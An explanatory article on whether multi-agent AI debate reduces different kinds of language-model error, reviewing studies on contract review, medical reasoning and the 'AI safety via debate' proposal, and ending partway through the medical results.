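# Does AI debate reduce fabrication, misinterpretation and other kinds of error?

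## What is AI debate, and what kinds of error can it reduce?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes that look like correct answers. They cite sources that do not exist, misrepresent documents the user supplied and leave out information the user needed. Researchers have proposed debate as one remedy. Two or more agents, each a running copy of a language model with its own instructions, read and challenge each other's answers before the system produces a final one. The agents may run on different models or all on the same one, in which case the debate is called homogeneous.

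Debate is intuitively appealing mostly because a second reader often catches what the first one missed. It is less clear whether this works when the second reader is a copy of the first, or whether it works equally well for every kind of error. Researchers use "debate" for at least three arrangements, which differ in who argues and who decides.

### Three arrangements

Peer debate has no judge or moderator. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the same question to several copies of one model, usually three. Each copy first answered alone, then received the others' answers in its prompt with a request to update its own. This exchange could repeat for further rounds. The copies usually converged on an answer. When they didn't, the system took the majority answer, according to the conference version of the paper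 (2024).

The experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, but the results made the method popular. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 77% for a single copy of the model, 81% for a majority vote among copies that never saw each other's work, and 85% with debate. On short biographies of computer scientists, the score rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* (2023) introduced the method to the public with the proverb that two heads are better than one, and presented it as a way to reduce hallucination, which is plausible output that has no basis.

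Du and colleagues also offered an explanation, and much of the later literature tests some version of it. When the model was unsure of a fact, its copies tended to give different versions, and they dropped the disputed items during the debate. In the paper's own example, however, a false claim survived. One copy wrote that David S. Johnson had won the 2013 Turing Award, which went to Leslie Lamport. After reading the other copy's draft, it repeated the claim and added a correct detail from that draft, that Johnson had won the Knuth Prize.

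The explanation is also limited, because the procedure doesn't show whether an answer that all the copies share is right or wrong. Du and colleagues found it very hard to persuade any copy to change an answer that every copy gave. In some debates, every copy began with a wrong sum and the group still reached the right one. Other debates converged on a wrong answer, which the copies then confidently affirmed.

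An older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), was meant to let people train AI systems on questions too hard for those people to check. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so training rewards each agent for exposing flaws in the other's case.

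"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point on which the agents still disagree, rather than compare every destination.

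The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as a hypothesis to test. They supported it with an analogy from the theory of computation and a small experiment. In the analogy, a judge limited to a feasible amount of computation can check one agent's answer to any problem in the class NP, where solutions are easy to verify. If two agents debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. In the experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither provides much evidence about how well people judge arguments in ordinary language.

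The role panel is the arrangement closest to office practice. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) presents a contract-review system in which a model first extracts clauses from a contract. A Skeptic then challenges each extraction with questions suited to its type, such as whether a figure appears word for word in the contract. A Supporter defends the extraction using only verbatim quotations. After at most two rounds and a separate search of the contract by a verifier, another agent reads the transcript and decides. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on one model. They judge a claim separately, read each other's arguments and may revise their verdicts, which are then combined by a fixed rule rather than another model. Ji points out that such agents can draw attention to a detail the others overlooked but cannot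 add a source that none of them received.

"Judge" has two meanings in research on AI debate. A deciding judge settles the debate and is part of the system being tested. A scoring model grades the output afterwards for the researchers, and its verdicts never reach the debaters.

### Four errors in a supply contract

Suppose a buyer asks a model to summarise a supply contract. The example below adapts clauses that Yadav and Gurugubelli discuss. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a non-compete clause restricts a party from doing business with a rival or becoming one.

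| What the contract contains | What the summary contains | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the supplier's liability | A liability cap of $5 million | Fabrication |
| An indemnity against third-party claims, "except as provided in Section 4.2" | An indemnity against all third-party claims | Misinterpretation |
| A non-compete clause | No mention of a non-compete clause | Omission |
| A right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice | That right in one paragraph, and in another a ban on leaving before the term ends | Logical inconsistency |

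The invented cap misleads the buyer about the most it could recover, and the company may plan around that figure for months. The missing exception makes a promise look broader than it is. Dropping an exception also leaves something out, so it resembles an omission. But the error is a misinterpretation if the model found the clause and misstated its content, and an omission if the whole clause is missing.

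*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most widely used classification, which instead sorts errors by what the output should have agreed with. *Factuality* errors depart from facts about the world. Some are contradictions, which a reference can refute, such as the statement that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. Others are fabrications, which no reference can confirm. The survey's example is a claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no record exists.

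*Faithfulness* errors are inconsistent with what the user supplied or with the rest of the output. Huang and colleagues distinguish instruction inconsistency (answering a question when the user asked for a translation of it), context inconsistency (placing the source of the Nile in the mountains when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region) and logical inconsistency (concluding from 2x = 8 that x = 3).

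This scheme classes both errors in the supply contract example, the invented cap and the misstated indemnity, as context inconsistency, because both depart from the document. A study that reported only that category could not show whether debate had removed one and left the other. An older division, which Huang and colleagues also describe, distinguishes them better. It separates output that conflicts with the source (intrinsic) from output that the source cannot verify (extrinsic). The misstated indemnity is clearly intrinsic. The invented cap is extrinsic if the contract is merely silent on caps, though a lawyer might well argue that a complete contract with no cap contradicts it.

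The clash over termination is a logical inconsistency under any scheme. The missed non-compete has no obvious category, since the classification covers what a model wrongly wrote, but it could count as an instruction inconsistency if the buyer had asked for every restrictive clause. The factuality categories apply only when the summary makes claims about things outside the contract. For example, it might add that Delaware has no specialist court for business disputes, which any account of the Delaware Court of Chancery refutes. If it adds that 12% of supply contracts contain a similar cap, there may be nothing to check the figure against.

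### Two tests for fabrication

"Fabrication" therefore has at least two working definitions, and they can give different verdicts on the same sentence.

One way to test for fabrication is to check whether something a model reports is absent from a given source. Yadav and Gurugubelli used a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause. They counted a model's report of a clause as a fabrication if the experts had found no clause of that type in the contract. Whether a clause is present depends only on the contract, so the answer is yes or no.

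The other test is whether any available reference can settle the claim. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) broke models' explanations of medical exam answers into single claims. A scoring model compared each claim with the exam material and an expert's explanation and, if those didn't settle it, with passages retrieved from a library of 346,691 medical passages. A claim counted as a contradiction if a reference refuted it, and as a fabrication if no reference could support or refute it. On this test a true statement counts as fabricated if the library doesn't cover it, and a larger library would change the count without any change in the model. Jang and colleagues therefore call their labels proxies.

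The reported effects of collaboration also differ by test. By the source test, debate cut invented clauses by 45% in the contract experiment. By the reference test, fabrication rose for one model in the medical study, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. When three specialist copies of the model answered and a moderator combined their views, the share of fabricated claims rose from 0.147 to 0.174, while the share of contradicted claims fell from 0.056 to 0.049. The studies also used different models, tasks and arrangements of agents, so the choice of test cannot explain the whole difference. But readers who see fabrication fall in one abstract and rise in another should first check whether both define it the same way.

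The early biography result fails both tests. Du and colleagues took a list of facts about each scientist from Wikipedia and had a model check whether the generated biography was consistent with each fact. As they acknowledged, this check would miss an invented prize unrelated to the listed facts. The rise from 66.0% to 73.8% is evidence that debate improved agreement with known facts. It is much weaker evidence that debate removed invented claims, although later papers often cite it for that.

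### What a single error rate hides

Many evaluations avoid these problems of definition by reporting one overall error rate, but this creates another problem. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a model reviews a stack of supply contracts, first alone and then with a skeptic that strikes out any clause the supporter fails to defend.

| Error | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
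| Fabrication | 40 | 22 |
| Misinterpretation | 30 | 30 |
| Omission | 20 | 38 |
| Logical inconsistency | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The skeptic removed 18 invented clauses and 18 real ones, so the total number of errors did not change. An evaluation that reported only the total would show no effect from debate. But the change helps a buyer who mainly fears relying on a protection that does not exist, and hurts a buyer who needs to learn about the non-compete.

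Real systems show the same thing. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's audit, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-32B each got the content wrong in about 52% of the clauses they had correctly located. GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that weren't in the contract, while Qwen3-32B tended to omit conditions that were. Gemini 3 Flash also had the lowest error rate of the four audited models when only real clauses were counted, but the highest when invented clauses were included, because it invented the most.

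### Priors

Most explanations of why debate removes some errors and leaves others rely on the models' priors. A prior is an expectation a model has from its training, before it processes anything the user supplies. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measures a prior by asking the model a question with no document attached and treating its answer as the prior. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When given the reference page, which listed 30 mg, it answered 30 mg. When given a page altered to list 3 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

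Wu and colleagues use "prior bias" for cases where the model keeps its own wrong answer although the document has the right one. This was rare for single facts even in 2024, when GPT-4o did it about 4% of the time. GPT-4o was far more likely (61%) to give up a correct answer of its own for a wrong figure in the document. Prior bias is probably more common where the text is long and differs only slightly from the usual wording, as in a contract.

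In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured how strong the priors are for contracts. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Practising and other experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals work, and only a third to the specific language of the contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but their accuracy fell to around 60% when the parties had agreed something idiosyncratic. Predicting hidden text is not the same as misreading visible text, but the results show that a prior would mislead on unusual exceptions, which are often terms that someone paid a lawyer to insert.

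Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect such an effect in their own data. Models did badly on numerical clauses despite explicit instructions about what to exclude, and the researchers attribute this to an expectation that liability caps are usually $5 million or $10 million. The problem also occurs outside law. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), a test of textual analysis, includes a question that quotes Othello calling Desdemona an "excellent wretch" and asks how the speech shows his jealousy. It does not, because at that point he suspects nothing and "wretch" is a term of endearment, but the play's reputation makes the wrong answer seem plausible. Even the strongest models in the test still had trouble with misleading assumptions of this sort.

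A model's prior expectations can lead it to invent a detail as easily as to misread one. Huang and colleagues give the example of a news summary that calls a "Dr. Kim" South Korean when the article gave no nationality. Debate may not catch such an error if the other agents have the same expectation. Copies of one model do, and models trained on similar text may largely do so too, which is why researchers speak of shared priors. An agent that expects an ordinary indemnity may read "except as provided in Section 4.2" and still not object to a summary that omits those words.

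## Why did debate remove invented contract clauses but not misread ones?

Yadav and Gurugubelli counted errors in the same contracts before and after a debate. Invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, while misread clauses, which the model found but got wrong, went from 642 to 641. They attribute the difference to shared priors, since the Skeptic runs on the same model that extracted the clauses. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and either the system's design or the scoring could have produced similar numbers.

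### The answer key

The study used contracts from CUAD, a public collection that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built and describe in *CUAD* (2021). Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training highlighted the passages relevant to each clause type, such as governing law, exclusivity and caps on liability, and three more annotators checked each highlight. The contracts come from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most.

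For each contract and clause type, the answer key contains either highlighted passages or, more often, nothing. In CUAD's 102 test contracts, 2,938 of the 4,182 questions have no answer (Tekin, 2026, *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*). A model reviewing such contracts therefore has many chances to report a clause that isn't there.

Yadav and Gurugubelli identified invented and missed clauses by comparing the model's answer, "present" or "not present", with the key. They identified misread clauses by asking a scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the extracted text was equivalent to the text highlighted in the key. To be equivalent, the two texts had to match on amounts, dates and notice periods, "shall" could not become "may", and any exception in one had to appear in the other.

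### Which clauses the models misread

In the first experiment, four models each reviewed all 510 contracts three times, making 249,252 clause-level decisions in total. Each model received the full contract and was told to use nothing else. Each got the content wrong in 51% to 57% of the clauses it correctly located, but the rate depended heavily on the type of clause.

| Model | Numeric | Obligation | Factual | Temporal |
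|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% |

The obligation group has 27 of the 41 types, including non-competes, licences and insurance duties. The numeric group has five types, such as liability caps and minimum purchases, and the temporal group has six, mostly dates and durations. Only document name, parties and governing law count as factual.

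Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute most of the gap to how much each kind of clause contains. An expiry date is usually one value to copy. An obligation has a verb that makes it binding or optional, conditions that trigger it, exceptions and a scope, and an error in any of these makes the extraction wrong. Error rates also varied between obligations, averaging 88.6% over the four models for services owed after termination and 42.7% for the right to terminate for convenience.

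A model can also avoid errors by reporting less. Llama 3.3 70B invented the fewest clauses and was the most accurate at deciding whether a clause was present. But it missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses in the contracts, and it found and correctly reproduced only 12.1% of them. Any claim that debate reduces invented clauses should therefore also report how many clauses were missed.

### The Risk Direction Index

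When the scoring model judged that an extraction contradicted the key, it also labelled the kind of mismatch. Two of the labels indicate a direction: "missing condition", where the model dropped a qualifier, and "extra condition", where it added one. The Risk Direction Index (RDI) combines them:

RDI = (p_extra − p_missing) / 100

Here p_extra and p_missing are the percentages of contradicted clauses with each label. The index is positive when the model mostly adds conditions and negative when it mostly drops them. For GPT-5.2, 21.0% of the contradicted clauses had an extra condition and the index was +0.161, so about 4.9% were missing one. For Qwen3-32B, 23.7% were missing a condition and the index was −0.202, so about 3.5% had an extra one. The 95% confidence intervals for the two models are narrow and far apart.

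Yadav and Gurugubelli argue that a compliance team should prefer a model that adds conditions, because a reviewer can see an addition and reject it. A team whose main problem is time spent on false alarms might prefer the opposite.

However, the index leaves out most of the errors, because between 62% and 71% of contradicted clauses were labelled as errors of scope, which have no direction. The "extra condition" label is also less reliable than it sounds. It is supposed to mean that the contract doesn't contain the condition, but the scoring model never received the contract. If a model copied a real condition from the sentence after the highlighted passage, the scoring model could easily have labelled it as an addition, so some of GPT-5.2's apparent inventions may be longer quotations.

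### How a clause passes through the debate

The second experiment used Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a small open model that Yadav and Gurugubelli chose because it ranked last of the five they compared. The model first extracted clauses on its own, and its decisions then went through a pipeline with six roles. It might, for example, report a $5 million liability cap in a contract that has none.

The Skeptic's questions are based on the weaknesses found in the first experiment. Here it asks whether the $5 million figure appears in the contract or is just a common value for such caps. The Supporter finds no sentence to quote, and the two agree that the cap is not in the contract.

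Two other roles take part only in certain cases. The model may rely on a real sentence of the wrong kind, such as one that excludes liability for lost profits without setting a maximum. If the Skeptic notices this in the first round, a Re-extractor goes back to the contract once and extracts the clause again. If the Skeptic and the Supporter still disagree after two rounds, an Arbiter decides, keeping the original extraction unless the evidence against it is strong.

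After the debate, a Verifier searches the contract independently and checks whether anything it finds fits the definition of a liability cap. A Judge then reads the transcript and the reports and makes the decision, within two rules:

- The Delete gate stops the Judge from removing a clause if the Verifier has confirmed that it is present.
- The Add gate stops the Judge from adding a clause unless the Verifier has confirmed it and the debaters agree.

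In this case the Verifier finds no cap, so the Judge can remove it.

Now suppose that the contract has a non-compete clause limited to a 50-mile radius, and the extraction drops the limit. The Skeptic also has a question about whether the extraction dropped any geographic limit. If the Skeptic spots the omission, the Judge can act on it. If it doesn't, no later step is likely to catch the error. The Supporter can quote the clause accurately and the Verifier confirms that the contract contains a non-compete, so the wrong version gains support from both. Neither gate applies, because nobody proposes to add or delete anything.

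### The numbers before and after debate

Yadav and Gurugubelli ran the pipeline once on 120 contracts, which required 4,920 decisions. They give the number of invented and contradicted clauses but not the number of clauses the model correctly located. That number can be worked out from another measure they report, the share of all reported clauses that were wrong for either reason:

share wrong = (contradicted + invented) / (located + invented)

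Before debate, 64.8% of the clauses the model reported were either contradicted or invented. There were 642 contradicted clauses and 524 invented ones, so the model must have located about 1,275 real clauses. After debate the share was 58.6%, and the same calculation gives about 1,297. The published miss rates then give the number of real clauses the model overlooked.

| | Before debate | After debate |
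|---|---|---|
| Absent clauses reported as present | 524 | 287 |
| Real clauses located | about 1,275 | about 1,297 |
| Located, with wrong content | 642 | 641 |
| Located, with right content | about 633 | about 656 |
| Real clauses missed | about 239 | about 218 |

In the reconstruction, located and missed clauses add up to about 1,514 before debate and 1,515 after, which is consistent with the true total staying the same, as it must.

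Of the located clauses, 50.4% had wrong content before debate and 49.4% after. This one-point drop is hard to tell from chance in a single run, because the rate had a standard deviation of up to 0.6 points when the same model repeated the task in the first experiment.

The system reported about 215 fewer clauses in total but missed 14.4% of the real ones, down from 15.8%, so it did not simply become more reluctant to report clauses. This is better than the trade-off in the earlier hypothetical example, where the skeptic struck out a real clause for every invented one.

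The pipeline still made new mistakes. It changed 12.8% of the decisions about whether a clause was present, or about 630. Since the number of correct decisions rose by only about 258, roughly 444 of the changes must have been right and 186 wrong. Some of the wrong changes removed real clauses and others added absent ones, but the published figures don't show how many there were of each.

The improvement also varied by type of clause. The share of absent clauses that the system reported as present fell by 8.2 percentage points for obligations, 5.8 for factual clauses, 3.6 for numeric clauses and 2.4 for temporal ones. Yadav and Gurugubelli had predicted this order and take the result as evidence that their questions targeted the right weaknesses.

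The result for obligations is the most convincing because the group is so large. The result for factual clauses rests on very few cases. Tekin found that all 102 of CUAD's test contracts have a document name and named parties, so a model cannot invent either, and that only 19 lack a governing-law clause. If the 120 contracts in the debate experiment are similar, about 22 of them lack one, and a drop of 5.8 points amounts to one or two clauses. The numeric result is somewhat disappointing. The models misread numeric clauses about as often as obligations, and the Skeptic had a question specifically about typical values, yet invented numeric clauses fell by less than half as much as invented obligations.

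Debate only slightly raised the share of real clauses that the system both found and reproduced correctly, from 41.8% to 43.3%. Without debate, GPT-5.2 scored 43.7% on the same contracts and Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.8%. Gemma with debate came first in the overall ranking, which averages each system's rank on five measures, but GPT-5.2 overtook it when the ranking gave more weight to finding real clauses.

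### Checking existence and checking content

Yadav and Gurugubelli argue that an invented clause is easy to expose because the Skeptic can ask for a quotation and none exists. A misread clause can be quoted, so catching the error requires noticing that the extraction and the contract differ in meaning. The Skeptic is poorly placed to notice this, they argue, because it has the same priors as the model that made the extraction. They add that this fits earlier evidence that language models struggle to correct their own reasoning.

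These are separate claims, and the first has support from research that involves no debate at all. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI agents could find faulty citations in legal writing. They took excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 descriptions of court rulings written by language models. The best agent ran on GPT-5 and could search legal databases. It reliably caught citations to cases that don't exist and citations that gave the wrong name for a case. It did less well when the case was real and the problem lay in what the brief said about it:

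- It caught 84.0% of misrepresented rulings.
- It caught 82.6% of misquotations, in which the researchers had swapped a word or two for synonyms.
- It caught 18.2% of wrong page references.

The figure for page references is partly due to missing data, because the agent often had trouble obtaining page numbers. The other two figures are fairly high, so an agent that looks up the source can clearly check content. But the agent also raised many false alarms. It caught 82.8% of errors overall, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 60.5%, which implies that about half of the citations it flagged were fine.

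The same gap appears in models' own citations. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test in which AI agents answer open questions in biomedicine, almost all of the cited papers and trials existed. Two scoring models read the title and abstract of each real source, and judged that 15.9% and 10.6% of the sources, respectively, did not support the claims that cited them. A program that only checked whether each reference exists would have passed all of these.

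If it is generally harder to check what a clause means than whether it exists, a Skeptic from a different company, trained on different data, would also catch more invented clauses than misread ones. The contract experiment would then have much the same result even if shared priors played no part. Evidence that shared priors matter would be a different model catching misreadings that a copy of the original model misses.

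### Other possible causes

Some of the difference may also come from the pipeline's design, which was much better equipped to handle invented clauses than misread ones. The Verifier searched independently to establish whether a clause was present and fit its definition. Both gates concerned adding or deleting clauses, and the Re-extractor ran only when the model had extracted the wrong clause. The system relied on the Skeptic's questions and the Judge's reading of the transcript to catch a dropped exception or an altered scope. For these errors, it had no independent second reading of the wording and no rule that forced a correction.

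It is unclear how much the debate contributed. The Skeptic and the Supporter agreed on 99.94% of the 4,920 decisions, which left the Arbiter about three disagreements to resolve. The average debate lasted 1.12 rounds, and Yadav and Gurugubelli conclude that the benefit did not come from longer deliberation.

The Skeptic may have been useful despite the high agreement. The two agents also agree when the Skeptic challenges a clause and the Supporter concedes that it can't find a quotation, as it should when the clause is invented. But the study doesn't report how often the Supporter conceded. Under the Delete gate, the Judge could remove a clause only if the Verifier had failed to confirm it. A system that searched the contract for every reported clause, without any debate, might have removed most of the same 237.

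Quotations also may not explain most of the removals, because many of the "invented" clauses probably quoted real text. A clause counts as invented even when a model reports a real passage but labels it as a type of clause that the contract lacks. The models' instructions warn against several such confusions, such as mistaking a clause that denies liability for liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance for a breach) for one that awards them.

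Tekin's system was an older kind of model that can only copy passages from the contract, so it cannot invent text. It still returned text for 45.4% of the questions that had no answer, partly because its settings favoured finding every real clause over avoiding false ones. When a model reports a real passage as the wrong type of clause, the Supporter can quote it word for word, and the Verifier has to compare it with the definition to expose the mistake. Gemma, by contrast, writes its answers freely and may well have invented some text, but nobody has counted how often.

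### Were the misread clauses really misread?

The count of misread clauses is also uncertain, because the scoring model compared each extraction with the annotators' highlights, and it is often unclear where a highlight should begin and end. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for legal language models, left CUAD out partly for this reason. For the parties to a contract, some annotations give a company's name, others a whole sentence, and others only a label such as "Franchisee". *LexGLUE* notes that this makes it unclear which version a model should return.

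Hendrycks and colleagues allowed for this in their scoring. They accepted an extraction if its overlap with the highlighted text was at least 0.5, measured as the number of words the two share divided by the number of words that appear in either. In *ContractEval* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues used the same measure on newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The four commercial models averaged between 0.44 and 0.51. These averages are close to the pass mark on a lenient test, and many of the models' answers would presumably fail a test that requires every condition to match.

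Some of the 642 contradicted clauses may thus be reasonable extractions that start or stop in a different place from the annotator's highlight. Debate can't fix these, because the Skeptic can't tell from the contract where an annotator stopped highlighting. The problem should be worst for long clauses, so it may also explain part of the gap between obligations and dates.

The scoring could also hide real improvements, because a clause with two mistakes still counts as contradicted after debate fixes one of them. This may have happened with Gemma, which dropped conditions from obligations more often than it added them before debate (an index of −0.078) but did both almost equally often afterward (−0.014). The Skeptic's questions about exceptions may have restored some missing conditions in clauses that remained wrong in other ways. They may also have led the system to add conditions that don't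 belong, and the published totals are compatible with both explanations.

### The comparisons nobody has run

The most direct test of shared priors would be to replace the Skeptic with a different model and leave everything else unchanged. If the new Skeptic caught many more misread clauses, that would strongly support the explanation. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not try this. They also did not run the Verifier without the debate, which would have shown what the debate adds.

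The paper also did not compare its tailored questions with an ordinary debate. Its abstract says that challenges aimed at measured weaknesses outperform generic ones, but its limitations section lists that comparison as future work. The results come from one run, one model and 120 contracts, and no human expert checked the scoring model's labels.

These weaknesses affect the finding about misread clauses much more than the finding about invented ones, because the count of invented clauses doesn't depend on the scoring model. The share of absent clauses reported as present fell from 15.4% to 8.4%. Repeated runs in the first experiment had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points on this measure, so the reduction is almost certainly real for this model and these contracts.

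The unchanged count of misread clauses is much less reliable, because it depends on 1,283 verdicts of "contradicted" from a model that was not given the contracts. A lawyer could check a sample of those clauses against the full text to establish how many were actually misread.

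## Does the same pattern hold in medical reasoning?

The contract experiment tested debate on one model and one kind of document. Jang and colleagues tested collaboration on four models and three medical tasks, and they also counted errors by type. Statements that contradicted a patient's records were about as common with collaboration as without it, which agrees with half of the contract finding. Fabrication fell for one model and rose for others, but they tested for fabrication so differently that this doesn't contradict the contract result.

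### Three ways to combine agents

Jang and colleagues compared a single agent with three systems, each made up of copies of one model:

- **Panel:** A diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker answer separately. A moderator combines their answers, with instructions to keep only conclusions that at least two of them support.
- **Debate:** Three agents answer, then read each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds. A final agent weighs their positions.
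- **Hierarchical:** Three agents propose answers, three more write improved versions after reading all the proposals, and a final agent combines those.

Only Debate has agents that respond to each other repeatedly. In all three systems, the agent that writes the final answer, called the aggregator, also receives the original question and any documents.

The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the very small Llama-3.2-3B, all with their reasoning modes off. Each system answered 200 items per task.

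| Task | What the system receives | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| MedExpQA | An exam case with answer options | Factual contradiction, fabrication |
| EHRNoteQA | A patient's discharge notes and a question about them | Contextual inconsistency, logical inconsistency |
| MIMIC-DI | A doctor's account of a hospital stay, and a discharge summary to check against it | Contextual inconsistency, logical inconsistency |

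### From a written explanation to an error rate

Every system had to explain its answer, and Jang and colleagues checked the explanations for errors. A system can choose the right option for a false reason, and a doctor may act on that reason.

A scoring model, Gemma-4-31B, checked each explanation claim by claim after removing near-duplicates. On the exam questions, the claim that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 1 diabetes would count as a contradiction, and an uncheckable claim that a symptom occurs in "roughly 12% of such presentations" would count as a fabrication. For the two tasks with documents, a claim counted as a contextual inconsistency only if the document contradicted it. The scoring model checked for logical inconsistencies by looking for pairs of claims that couldn't both be true of the same patient.

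The error rate is the share of wrong claims in each explanation, averaged over all explanations. If references contradict one of the ten claims in one explanation and one of the five in another, the contradiction rate is 15%. A system can therefore lower its rate by adding safe claims, without making fewer false ones.

Two of the researchers labelled 150 exam claims without seeing the scoring model's verdicts, and they agreed with each other on only 64%. The scoring model agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other, so it seems no worse than a human annotator. But the categories are evidently hard to apply, so small differences between systems may not mean much.

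### The effect depended on the model

Testing three systems with four models on three tasks gives 36 comparisons with a single agent. In 12 of them, the overall error rate changed by enough to distinguish from chance. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models. If collaboration had no effect, about two of the 36 would have met this threshold by chance.

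Collaboration improved the answers more often than it improved the explanations, so an evaluation that checked only the answers would have overstated the benefit. Collaboration raised the task score in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and a multi-agent system got the best score on every task.

Debate itself did slightly worse than the other two arrangements. The table gives overall error rates for the strongest and weakest cases.

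| Task and model | Single agent | Panel | Debate | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | 32.6% | 35.1% | 32.5% |
| Patient notes, GPT-5.4-mini | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Patient notes, Llama-3.2-3B | 14.2% | 13.9% | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Debate has the highest rate of the three collaborative systems in every row, though often by less than a percentage point. Jang and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is reliably better than another, and that the choice of model matters far more.

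A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether collaboration will make its explanations more reliable. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini on both multiple-choice tasks, yet collaboration never measurably reduced DeepSeek's overall error rate.

### Results by type of error

GPT-5.4-mini was the only model to improve on both kinds of factual error. Contradictions fell from 4.2% to 3.4% of its claims under the Hierarchical system, and fabrications from 11.0% to 9.6% under the Panel. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B got worse on both under all three systems.

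In the case mentioned earlier, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash under the Panel made about seven fewer claims per thousand that a reference could refute, but 27 more that no reference could settle.

Contextual inconsistency, the closest match to a misread clause, was about as common in each model's collaborative systems as in its single agent, with small differences in either direction. On MIMIC-DI, this category also includes some oversights, because a system may wrongly assert that the doctor's account doesn't mention a condition.

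Logical inconsistency changed the most in relative terms. On the patient notes, it fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of claims for GPT-5.4-mini under the Hierarchical system and rose from 1.5% to 2.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash improved slightly and Qwen3-32B changed little. But these rates are based on very few cases. GPT-5.4-mini's single-agent explanations contained only ten contradictory pairs across all 200 questions. Annotators also found logical inconsistency the hardest to judge.

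Jang and colleagues did not count omissions. This matters most for the Panel, whose moderator is told to drop any point that only one specialist raised. If only the pharmacist notices a dangerous drug interaction and the moderator drops it, that omission would not count as an error in the study.

### Why fabrication fell in contracts but not here

In the contract experiment, every reported clause could be checked against the contract. In the exam experiment, a claim counted as fabricated whenever neither the expert's explanation nor the library of medical passages could confirm or refute it. Some of these claims may not have been fabricated, so Jang and colleagues call the fabrication rate an upper bound.

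The number of claims counted as "fabricated" depends on the library used to check them. In a pilot test of 336 claims that the experts' explanations had left open, the passages supplied with the exam questions settled 42%, while the researchers' own library settled 68%. Switching to the researchers' library would thus cut that number from about 195 to about 108 for this group.

The extra claims counted as fabrications for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash under the Panel may therefore be invented, or accurate but not covered by textbooks. Three specialists probably give a moderator more detail to include than a single agent would produce. A doctor could check a sample of the new claims to find out whether they are true.

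The agents were also less able to catch fabrications. In the contract system, the Skeptic could ask for a quotation and the Verifier could search the contract. On the exam questions, no agent had the expert's explanation or the library, so the only check on a claim was the recall of another copy of the same model.

The tasks with patient records would allow a fairer comparison with the contract tasks, because an invented diagnosis resembles an invented clause. The scoring model marked claims that the records neither supported nor contradicted, but Jang and colleagues left those claims out of the published rates, which cover only contradictions. The medical results therefore give some support to the contract finding on misreading, but the finding on invention remains untested in medicine.

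### More agents or a better aggregator

Adding copies of the model made almost no difference. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, increasing each system from three copies to seven. On average, factual errors rose by 0.5 percentage points and errors on the patient notes fell by 0.2. Only one of the 12 changes was distinguishable from chance. Four more copies would probably have helped if their mistakes were largely independent.

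Changing the aggregator had a much larger effect. The researchers gave the Hierarchical system's saved proposals to a different model for the final step.

| Proposals from | Aggregator | Exam claims that a reference refutes | Claims that contradict the patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 1.9% |
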